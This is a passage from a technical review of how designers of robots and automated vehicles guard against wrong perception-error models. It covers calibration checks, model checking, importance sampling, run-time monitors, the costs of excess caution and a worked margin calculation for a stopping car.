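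To check that the settings had the intended effect, they divided the squared errors by the reported variance. In one dimension, this ratio averages 1 when the reported spread is right, and 2.25 when a car reports a spread of 0.5 m but the true spread is 0.75 m. Any designer with a reference measurement can make the same check.

The table gives the results for the densest of three crowds. A collision is any time step in which the centres of the robot and a pedestrian are less than 0.8 m apart.

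| Prediction | Localisation | Runs reaching the goal | Steps in collision | Average predicted risk | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 4.82% | 0.09% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47.3% | 5.31% | 0.04% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95.4% | 4.06% | 1.59% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67.3% | 4.83% | 0.76% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

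With overconfident prediction, the planner computed a risk below 0.1 per cent, while the robot spent about 5 per cent of its time in collision. Forecasting the overall collision rate at every step, which requires no model, would have given a log loss of about 0.2, far better than these forecasts achieved. Only the combination of underconfident prediction and overconfident localisation clearly beat this constant forecast on both scores. It was also the slowest combination, at 57 seconds per run compared with about 47 for the others.

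When localisation and prediction were both underconfident, the robot drove faster than with underconfident prediction alone, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 95 to 67 per cent. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The table allows another explanation, because underconfident localisation lowered the share even more when prediction was overconfident, from 88 to 47 per cent. The filter's noise settings can change the position estimate as well as its reported uncertainty, so that estimate may have been less accurate.

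The predicted risk was below the actual collision rate in all 12 combinations of crowd and calibration, including those meant to exaggerate uncertainty. The formulas suggest this is because the planner checks for pedestrians in a square 0.8 m wide centred on the robot, whereas the score counts a collision anywhere within a circle 1.6 m wide, which has about three times the area. A pedestrian known to be exactly 0.6 m ahead therefore counts as a collision in the score but adds no risk to the plan. Exaggerated uncertainty partly offsets this mistake by spreading some probability into the square, which may be part of the reason underconfident prediction scored better.

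Other details also limit the conclusions. One formula in the paper caps the collision risk at 5 per cent, while another rejects a plan only if its risk exceeds 95 per cent. If the program used the second, the limit rarely ruled out a plan. The scores cover only the next 0.05 seconds, not the two-second forecasts that determine the robot's route. The paper also gives no scores for the standard, unaltered uncertainties, so it doesn't show whether well-calibrated inputs produce well-calibrated risks. The experiment still shows that a planner can compute a risk near zero and collide often, and that scoring its forecasts exposes the problem.

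### Checking the model in a new environment

Scoring collision forecasts requires data on real or simulated collisions. Peper and colleagues instead check the error model itself. They use data from one environment to build an interval Markov model, in which probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. They then use data from another environment to judge whether the model still applies.

The model divides the state space into tiles, and repeated estimates are collected in each. Each estimate that occurs is given a confidence interval for its probability. A program called a model checker then finds the combination of probabilities within these intervals that makes success least likely. The result is a lower bound on the success probability for every system the model covers.

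The test counts the estimates in each tile again in the new environment. It then uses Bayes' rule with a uniform prior to turn the counts into a distribution over the possible error probabilities. The share of random samples from this distribution that fall inside the original intervals is the probability, given the new data, that the old model still holds in that tile.

The resulting guarantee has one probability nested inside another. For the waypoint agent, there might be a 78 per cent chance that the model covers the new environment, and a guarantee that the agent succeeds at least 58 per cent of the time in any environment the model covers. If both figures are sound, the overall probability of success is at least 0.78 × 0.58, or about 45 per cent. Wider intervals raise the chance that the model covers the new environment but lower the guaranteed success rate.

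The 78 per cent in this example is not sound in that sense, because it is the median over all tiles and the theorem requires the model to hold in every tile at once. Peper and colleagues treat the tiles separately, so if the model had a 78 per cent chance of holding in each of the 576 tiles, the chance that it held in all of them would be practically zero. They chose the median because tiles with little data give very low values, and the median can still serve as an alarm when conditions change. The intervals have a similar weakness, because the published procedure corrects for the number of possible estimates in a tile but not for the number of tiles. It also creates no interval for an estimate that never occurred in the original data.

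In the waypoint study, the alarm worked perfectly on the cases tested. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment and zero for all ten biased ones. But even the smallest bias tested halved the success rate. The study excluded small changes because they could not be classified clearly, although these are the changes a designer would most want to detect, before they caused many failures.

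From the usual starting point, the model checker guaranteed a success rate of only 69 per cent in one calculation and 58 per cent in another, although the agent never failed in the unbiased tests. The guaranteed rate also depended heavily on tile size, rising from 3.6 per cent with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5 per cent at 0.75 units and 99.98 per cent at 0.5 units. The 69 per cent calculation also used 0.5-unit tiles, so the 99.98 per cent figure may refer to a different starting point.

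In the other case study, mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill while a neural network estimates its position from noisy camera images. The model checker guaranteed success with probability 0.9991 from two states. In both, the car was already close to the goal and at or near its top speed, so the guarantee does not cover the difficult part of the climb. Peper and colleagues checked the model only against new data with the same image noise, not against data from a new visual environment.

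Scale is also an obstacle. Mountain car has only two state variables, but its model has about 23,000 transitions and takes five minutes to build. Peper and colleagues suggest using smaller tiles only where needed, and using statistical models that share data between neighbouring states.

### Carrying differences through a chain of components

Often separate teams have tested the parts of a system, but nobody has tested the whole system. For example, a sensor supplier might have compared the real sensor with its simulation, and another team might have done the same for the perception software. Reeb and colleagues combine the results of such component tests into an upper bound on the failure probability of the whole system.

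They measure the difference between real and simulated signals by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(x, y) be a similarity score that is high when x and y are close, let X and X′ be independent real samples, and let Y and Y′ be independent simulated ones. Then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For common choices of k it is positive otherwise.

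The calculation starts with a bound on the difference between real and simulated inputs to the first component. An optimiser then assigns weights to recorded input-output pairs from that component's tests. It chooses the weights that make the weighted outputs differ most from the simulated outputs while keeping the weighted inputs within the bound of the simulated inputs. This largest difference becomes the input bound for the next component. After the last component, another optimisation finds the highest failure probability consistent with the final bound.

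Suppose a few of a camera system's recorded approaches took place in fog. If the real inputs may differ from the simulated ones, the optimiser can give the foggy approaches more weight and pass their larger errors on to the controller. This method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which component data determine how far the errors can differ. Because it only reweights recorded approaches, it cannot account for fog if the recordings contain none.

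The bound is therefore guaranteed only if the recorded inputs cover every input that occurs in use and the output distribution for each is known. Reeb and colleagues concede that a designer with this information would practically know how each component behaves. The number of tests needed to cover the inputs densely also grows exponentially with their dimension, so dense coverage is infeasible for raw images.

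The simulation serves only as a fixed reference point, so the proof works even if the simulation is very inaccurate, though the bound will probably be looser. The table gives the percentage of 40 trials in which each method's upper bound fell below the true failure rate of 1 per cent.

| Simulation | Discrepancy propagation | Simulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right models, right inputs | 5.0% | 0% |
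| Wrong models, right inputs | 0% | 22.5% |
| Right models, wrong inputs | 0% | 67.5% |
| Wrong models, wrong inputs | 0% | 67.5% |

The bounds were loose, which makes it easier for them to be valid. The average bound for each problem ranged from 1.1 to 36 per cent with the right inputs and from 13 to 93 per cent with the wrong ones. Wrong component models hardly changed the bounds, so most of the looseness came from small samples and worst-case reasoning. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are too high for most safety claims. They suggest using the method as a check before expensive road tests, or when only one component of an existing system changes.

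The last step also assumes that, beyond the failure threshold, worse outcomes are always less likely. A detector that sometimes reports the lorry behind a stopped car instead of the car itself would violate this assumption, because its error distribution has a second peak far from zero.

None of the test problems is a perception system, and the method passes through the components only once. In a closed loop, the controller's action changes the next image, so a designer would have to treat every time step as another set of components. Reeb and colleagues leave feedback loops to future work.

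### Sampling rare failures

Even with a suitable error model, a simulation may need too many runs to observe a rare failure. Estimating the stopping car's probability of 0.00135 to within a standard error of one tenth takes about 74,000 ordinary runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous errors more often and giving each a smaller weight. If p is the density of the error model and q the density used for sampling, each run has the weight

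w(ε) = p(ε)/q(ε).

To estimate the collision probability, the designer averages the weights over all runs, counting each run without a collision as zero. If the designer draws errors from a Gaussian centred on 1.5 m instead of zero, with the same spread of 0.5 m, half the runs end in a collision. About 340 of these runs give the same precision as 74,000 runs with the Gaussian centred on zero.

Importance sampling still estimates the probability under the model p. If the true spread is 0.75 m, both importance sampling and ordinary simulation will converge to the wrong value of 0.00135, though importance sampling will do so faster.

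Once the designer knows from simulation which errors cause a collision, they can test the decision's sensitivity to the error model by replacing p with another model and recalculating the weights, without further runs. This requires a sampling distribution with tails at least as wide as those of every model tested. With the sampling spread of 0.5 m, weights for the 0.75 m model would grow without limit as the error increased, and a few extreme runs would dominate the estimate. The problem is worse for a sequence of errors, because the weights for separate frames multiply.

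Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prevent extreme weights by mixing two sampling distributions. A share c of the samples comes from a region where failures seem likely, and the rest comes from the original model. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − c). With N runs, an average weighted failure count Z and a sample variance V, the failure probability is at most

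Z + √(2V log(2/δ)/N) + 7W log(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

with confidence 1 − δ.

With c = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone keeps the bound above 0.001 until about 17,000 runs have been completed. If no failures occur, 3,000 ordinary runs establish the same limit. The weighted bound becomes more useful when failures do occur and the sampler finds them efficiently, because it then approaches the true probability faster as the number of runs grows.

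Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a car following another. They calculated a set of supposedly safe starting states assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated it with braking of only 3 m/s². Their bound converged faster than the ordinary one. The simulation tests the method under a wrong braking model, but it still assumes that starting states are uniformly distributed. If real drivers more often start near the edge of the safe set, where the braking margin is smallest, the real failure rate could be higher than the certified one.

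### Checking errors while the machine runs

All these tests happen before the machine enters service, but conditions may change afterwards. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a method for learning the error distribution during use. A second neural network receives the same sensor data as the perception system and predicts how large that system's errors are likely to be.

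Training this network requires examples of errors, which the robot collects without human labels. It can compare estimates from its ordinary cameras with those from a better sensor that only some robots in a fleet carry. It can also compare an early estimate of an object with one made after seeing the object from several positions.

Rabiee and Biswas first applied the method to software that tracks a robot's position by following points in camera images. The second network learned to rate points on shadows, reflections and pedestrians as unreliable. On more than 7 km of difficult recordings from a university campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 m, and the error in measured movement fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent. On KITTI, an easier driving dataset, the improvement was negligible. In two simulated drives with fast turns, tracking failed more often than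 before, because the software discarded unreliable points and could not find enough others.

They also predicted errors of more than 1 m in a neural network's depth estimates from pairs of images. Recall was 0.87 on new drives through a familiar simulated city and 0.82 in a neighbourhood absent from the training data. These figures appear to average the recall for errors and for correct estimates, since another method that flagged almost nothing scored 0.50. The decline was modest, but both places were in the same simulator and were recorded with the same virtual cameras. Averaging three copies of the error-predicting network made almost no difference in the new neighbourhood.

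The training labels measure disagreement between the ordinary cameras and the better sensor, which can differ from the actual error. If neither detects a glass door, their readings agree and the network learns that the scene is safe. The network also needs retraining whenever the perception system changes, because the new system may make different errors.

More recent run-time checks look for other signs of trouble, but they can share the weaknesses of the perception system they monitor. The runway-corner check of Bruvik and colleagues (2026) can miss an error that shifts all the corners together. RiskMonitor (2025) has no basis for raising an alarm about a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the driving network's internal signals.

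Suppose a perception system fails dangerously in one scene in 1,000, and its monitor misses a tenth of the failures in tests. The designer would expect one undetected failure in 10,000 scenes. But if half the failures on the road occur in conditions unfamiliar to both systems, and the monitor misses 80 per cent of those, there is one undetected failure in about 2,200 scenes. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed suggest that this can happen, since the software meant to detect impaired cameras failed in the same glare and dust as the cameras.

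To find failures that the perception system and its monitor share before release, a designer can leave one condition, such as fog, out of the training data for both, then test them together in that condition. The monitor's score on only the scenes where perception fails would be a better estimate of its value than its accuracy over all driving.

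## Choosing how cautious to be

Every method of guarding against a wrong error model has a setting that someone must choose, such as α for CVaR, the radius of an ambiguity set, the confidence level of a bound, or a margin in metres. A more cautious setting protects against more ways the model could be wrong, but it also slows the machine down and produces more false alarms, some of which cause accidents.

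### Slow robots and needless braking

A robot that overestimates the danger around it may slow down or stop in a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Serfling and colleagues produced a mild form of it in their simulated corridor by overstating the planner's uncertainty about pedestrians' movements. The table compares this cautious setting with a confident one that understates that uncertainty. Multiplying the trip time by the share of time steps in collision gives the approximate time in collision per trip.

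| Crowd | Setting | Trip time | Steps in collision | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Confident | 43.0 s | 1.39% | 0.6 s |
| Sparse | Cautious | 58.4 s | 1.61% | 0.9 s |
| Medium | Confident | 46.4 s | 3.12% | 1.4 s |
| Medium | Cautious | 62.6 s | 2.46% | 1.5 s |
| Dense | Confident | 47.3 s | 4.82% | 2.3 s |
| Dense | Cautious | 56.9 s | 4.06% | 2.3 s |

The cautious robot took 20 to 36 per cent longer to reach its goal. In the medium and dense crowds, it spent a smaller share of its time in collision, but its total collision time hardly changed because its trips were longer. A simulated measure of how much the robot disturbed the pedestrians rose by 24 to 74 per cent, probably because it was among them for longer. Caution helped the robot reach its goal more often in the dense crowd. The times and collision figures cover only the runs in which the robot reached its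 goal.

Excessive caution can also make an alarm useless, because a driver would soon learn to ignore it. In 100 driving scenarios, Antonante and colleagues found that the worst-case method raised about 67 more alarms than their own method but caught only one more collision.

If the car brakes automatically, a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway.

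The danger depends heavily on how long the car in front brakes. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. To avoid a collision, the car behind needs a gap of 9 m if the front car brakes for one second and then holds its new speed, and 30 m if the front car brakes to a stop.

Suppose a more sensitive detector prevents one collision in 100,000 hours of driving but adds one needless stop every 100 hours, or 1,000 needless stops for each collision prevented. If more than one in 1,000 of those stops ends in a rear-end collision, the detector causes more collisions than it prevents. The rear-end collisions may be less severe, so the designer has to compare the severity of the collisions as well as their number.

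### NASA's analysis of diluted collision probabilities

NASA has measured how much work extra caution would create for its satellite operators. A computed collision probability may be low only because the tracking is poor, an effect called dilution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compared two conservative remedies with the usual rule of acting when the computed probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

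One remedy is to use the highest collision probability that better tracking might produce. A program shrinks the uncertainty step by step, keeping its shape and the estimated miss distance fixed, until the probability peaks. In one archived encounter, this raised the probability from about 6 in a billion to 5 in a million, still below the threshold. In another, it raised the probability from about 7 in ten million to 4.6 in 10,000, high enough to consider a manoeuvre. However, new tracking data usually change the estimated miss distance too, so the peak may not be the true maximum.

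The other remedy is a version of Balch and colleagues' proposal. The analyst draws a 95 per cent confidence ellipse for the satellites' relative position and recommends a manoeuvre if the ellipse overlaps a circle representing their combined size.

Hejduk and colleagues applied the rules to about 11,000 encounters from 2017 and 2018, involving 12 NASA spacecraft in orbits about 700 km up. The table shows how many encounters with diluted probabilities would require action under each rule.

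| Time before closest approach | Usual rule | Maximum probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Operators usually have to decide about two days ahead. At that point, the maximum-probability rule doubles the number of manoeuvres in diluted encounters, and the ellipse rule multiplies it by 7.6. Diluted encounters make up only 40 to 45 per cent of those that call for action, so the total workload grows less. Hejduk and colleagues estimate that the maximum-probability rule would multiply the total by about 1.6. That agrees with the one-day counts, but the two-day counts give about 1.4. By the same two-day calculation, the ellipse rule would nearly quadruple the total.

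Instead of either remedy, they recommend that operators treat a diluted probability like any other and manoeuvre only when the data give positive evidence of danger. A manoeuvre has risks of its own, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's scientific work. They also argue that operators already accept a much larger risk from debris they cannot track. About 500,000 pieces of debris are at least 1 cm across, large enough to end most missions, but the catalogue lists only about 22,000 objects. They expected a new radar, the US Air Force's Space Fence, to enlarge the catalogue three to ten times, mostly with poorly tracked objects. Doubling the number of manoeuvres on top of that increase would be untenable for many satellites.

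The workload argument is strong, though the study does not measure how many collisions either remedy would prevent. At two days, the maximum-probability rule adds 47 manoeuvres, each for an encounter with a computed probability below 1 in 10,000. Taken at face value, those probabilities imply fewer than 0.005 expected collisions in total, but Balch and colleagues dispute taking them at face value. The debris argument is weaker, because a risk that nobody can remove is a poor reason for an operator to accept one it can. The paper's decision table also gives "No Conclusion" for a low diluted probability, which is hard to reconcile with treating that probability as a sound estimate of the risk.

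The recommendation suits satellites because doing nothing is nearly always safe for them, but a car heading towards a stopped object will hit it if it does nothing. Slowing down delays the car by a few seconds and gives its sensors time to produce a better estimate.

### Using a confidence level

The most direct way to set a margin is to use recorded errors and a confidence level. Suppose the stopping car's designer has recorded 5,000 independent approaches and wants the probability of an overestimate larger than the margin to be at most 0.002. If she sets the margin at the fifth-largest recorded overestimate, she can be at least 95 per cent confident that it meets this limit. The margin would miss the limit only if fewer than five of the 5,000 errors were in the worst 0.002 of the distribution. The expected number there is ten, and the probability of fewer than five is only about 3 per cent.

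For 99 per cent confidence, she has to use the third-largest overestimate. How much this increases the margin depends on the tail of the error distribution. The margin typically rises from about 1.56 to 1.64 m if the errors are Gaussian with a spread of 0.5 m, and from about 3.0 to 3.7 m if they follow the t distribution with the same spread.

This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it accounts only for sampling error, so a higher confidence level does not protect against conditions missing from the records.

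### Using a trade-off curve

A designer can also run the system at several settings and plot its failures against its performance. The curve often has a bend, beyond which added caution reduces performance much faster. In the parking test of Wang and colleagues, the looser risk limit prevented most collisions and barely raised the planning cost, while the stricter one prevented some of the rest but more than tripled that cost.

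The position of the bend can depend on which failure the designer plots. In Serfling and colleagues' dense crowd, the planner's standard settings gave a trip time of 48.2 seconds, with 4.20 per cent of steps in collision. They achieved most of the cautious setting's reduction in collisions for about a tenth of the extra time. But only 78 per cent of runs reached the goal, fewer than with either the confident or the cautious setting, so a designer who plotted only completed trips would reject the settings that a plot of collisions favours.

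If the designer can express collisions and lost performance in the same units, she should increase the margin until the performance lost by adding another centimetre is as bad as the collisions it would prevent. Suppose that stopping 1 m farther back on 1,000 approaches is as bad as one low-speed collision. The best margin is then where the density of the error distribution falls to 0.001 per metre, which is 1.83 m for the Gaussian model and 2.94 m for the t distribution. A trade-off curve therefore does not protect against a wrong error model if she calculates the curve from that model.

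### Using a required model error

The designer can instead decide how wrong the error model may be before the design fails. If the car has to meet a limit of 0.002 for any Gaussian spread up to 0.75 m, it needs a margin of 2.16 m. The same requirement can determine other settings. For example, if the margin is 1.5 m, CVaR needs an α of 0.94 to cover that spread.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, turns this calculation round. The designer fixes the requirement and works out how large a model error each design can withstand. Let U(h) be the set of all models within an error of size h from the estimated one, and let β be the highest acceptable failure probability. The robustness of a design is

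ĥ(β) = max{ h : the failure probability is at most β for every model in U(h) }.

Lecture slides from the Technion (2025), Ben-Haim's university, apply the idea to a vibrating structure. The designer should meet the vibration requirement and maximise robustness rather than minimise the vibration itself.

Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, describe two properties of every such robustness function. It falls as the requirement becomes stricter, and it is zero when the requirement equals the estimated model's prediction. A design that only just meets its limit according to the model therefore has no room for error in that model.

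One of their examples has the same numbers as the stopping car, with a failure threshold three standard deviations from the mean and an estimated failure probability of 0.00135. They trust the Gaussian density near the mean and let it be wrong by a fraction h farther out. For a failure probability limit β of up to twice the estimate, the robustness is then β/0.00135 − 1. The car's limit of 0.002 gives a robustness of 0.48, so the car still meets the limit if the true density in the tail is up to 48 per cent higher than the model's.

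The formula gives infinite robustness when the acceptable failure probability is more than twice the estimate. The total probability outside the trusted interval is fixed, so one tail can grow only by taking probability from elsewhere outside the interval. However, this limits the failure probability to twice the estimate only if the trusted interval reaches the threshold. If the designer trusts the density only within 1 m of the mean, 4.6 per cent of errors lie outside, and all of them could be overestimates above 1.5 m. Even a modest increase in the spread, to 0.75 m, raises the collision probability 17-fold, so a designer who relied on the infinite value would be badly misled.

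The chapter *Innovations and Info-Gaps* also uses robustness to choose between an established design and a new one that promises better performance but is less well understood. Suppose the estimated error spread is 0.5 m for an established camera and 0.4 m for a new one, but the designer thinks the new camera's estimate could be wrong by three times as large a fraction. She lets the true spread be up to 0.5(1 + h) for the established camera and 0.4(1 + 3h) for the new one. At a margin of 1.5 m, the new camera is more robust if the limit is 0.002 (robustness 0.10, against 0.04), but the established camera is more robust if the limit is 0.01 (0.29, against 0.20). The ranking changes at a limit of about 0.004.

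Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects that this kind of robustness is local. It measures how far a designer can move from the starting estimate before the design fails, so it is unsuitable when that estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. In the stopping-car example, with a limit of 0.002, the 1.5 m margin tolerates a spread of up to 0.52 m. The same margin on the same road can withstand an error of 27 per cent if the designer starts from the clear-air spread of 0.41 m and 4 per cent if she starts from 0.5 m, but it already fails if she starts from the fog spread of 1 m.

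Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology and raised similar concerns, including that users define the size of an error arbitrarily. They also found that applications focused almost entirely on uncertain parameters and usually ignored model structure and dependence between parameters. A perception designer could easily make the same mistake by varying the miss rate while assuming misses are independent.

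These objections limit what the robustness figure can justify, but they don't make it wrong. It measures how much error a design withstands in one chosen direction, and the designer still needs evidence about how much error to expect. She can also directly check distant possibilities, such as fog.

### What road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, including those caused by a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly. It calls a circumstance that sets off such a hazard a triggering condition, which for the stopping car could be fog or glare. The standard's clauses on evaluating known scenarios include verification of the sensing, while separate clauses on unknown scenarios require an evaluation of the remaining risk. Another clause covers problems that appear after the vehicle is in use.

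The standard also defines an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X km, and a validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour in a test run of Y hours. ISO leaves X and Y open in these examples, so the manufacturer must justify them. A manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without a severe accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that such accidents happen less than once in 100,000 hours, which is roughly the human rate used by Oboril and colleagues. Those hours would also have to include the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

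ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with unsafe behaviour caused by errors in the output of AI components. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. An August 2024 ISO draft has sections on managing uncertainty, choosing thresholds, calibrating a model's confidence and dealing with changes in the data after training. It also provides for periodic reassessment of the safety argument during use.

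ISO lists both documents as due for revision. Neither document's stated scope prescribes a risk measure, an ambiguity set or a confidence level, so a manufacturer has to choose and defend its own.

### A complete procedure for the stopping car

The designer can now choose a margin for the stopping car without relying on a single error model. She first requires a collision probability of at most 0.002 per approach, both in fog and averaged over all weather, because the average alone could hide a high risk on foggy days.

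She then lists the ways she has some reason to suspect the error model is wrong. The spread could be larger than measured, the sensor could be biased, and the tail could be heavier than a Gaussian's. The car might also move to the coast, where half of all approaches are foggy. For each possibility, she calculates the collision probability at the current margin of 1.5 m and the smallest margin that would meet the limit.

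| Error model | Collision probability at 1.5 m | Smallest margin | Collision probability at 2.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal Gaussian, spread 0.5 m | 0.00135 | 1.44 m | 0.000000003 |
| Spread 0.75 m | 0.023 | 2.16 m | 0.00006 |
| Bias 0.5 m | 0.023 | 1.94 m | 0.0000008 |
| Bias 0.5 m and spread 0.75 m | 0.091 | 2.66 m | 0.0007 |
| Student t, spread 0.5 m | 0.0069 | 2.33 m | 0.0011 |
| Coast, half of approaches in fog | 0.033 | 2.65 m | 0.0009 |
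| Fog only, spread 1 m | 0.067 | 2.88 m | 0.0019 |

The smallest margin that meets the limit under every model on the list is 2.88 m, which she rounds up to 2.9 m. The car will stop 1.4 m farther back than before. The new margin is much smaller than the 10 m or more that the general ambiguity sets required, because she has protected the car against seven specific distributions instead of every distribution within some distance.

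The table also shows which evidence would allow a smaller margin. If the car could reliably recognise fog, it could keep the 2.9 m margin for foggy approaches, but the model with both bias and extra spread would still require 2.66 m in clear air. About a hundred measured approaches would rule out a bias of 0.5 m, and the margin in clear air could then fall to the 2.33 m that the heavy-tailed model requires. About a hundred approaches could also rule out that model's particular t distribution, which puts 55 per cent of errors within 0.25 m of zero, compared with 38 per cent for the Gaussian. But the errors could look Gaussian near zero and still have a heavy tail. To be 95 per cent confident that a smaller margin meets the limit whatever the shape of the tail, she would need about 1,500 approaches without a single overestimate larger than that margin.

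She has to record the models that the margin does not cover. If errors in fog have a spread of 1 m and follow the t distribution, a 2.9 m margin gives a collision probability of 0.0076 in fog, and meeting the limit would take a margin of about 4.7 m. If the detector reports the lorry behind the stopped car more than once in 500 approaches, no practical margin meets the limit. A margin also does not help when the detector misses the object altogether. In the earlier glare example, the probability of missing it in all of the last six useful frames is 0.0106, five times the limit. The margin does not cover phantom objects either, and a larger margin only makes the car stop sooner for them.
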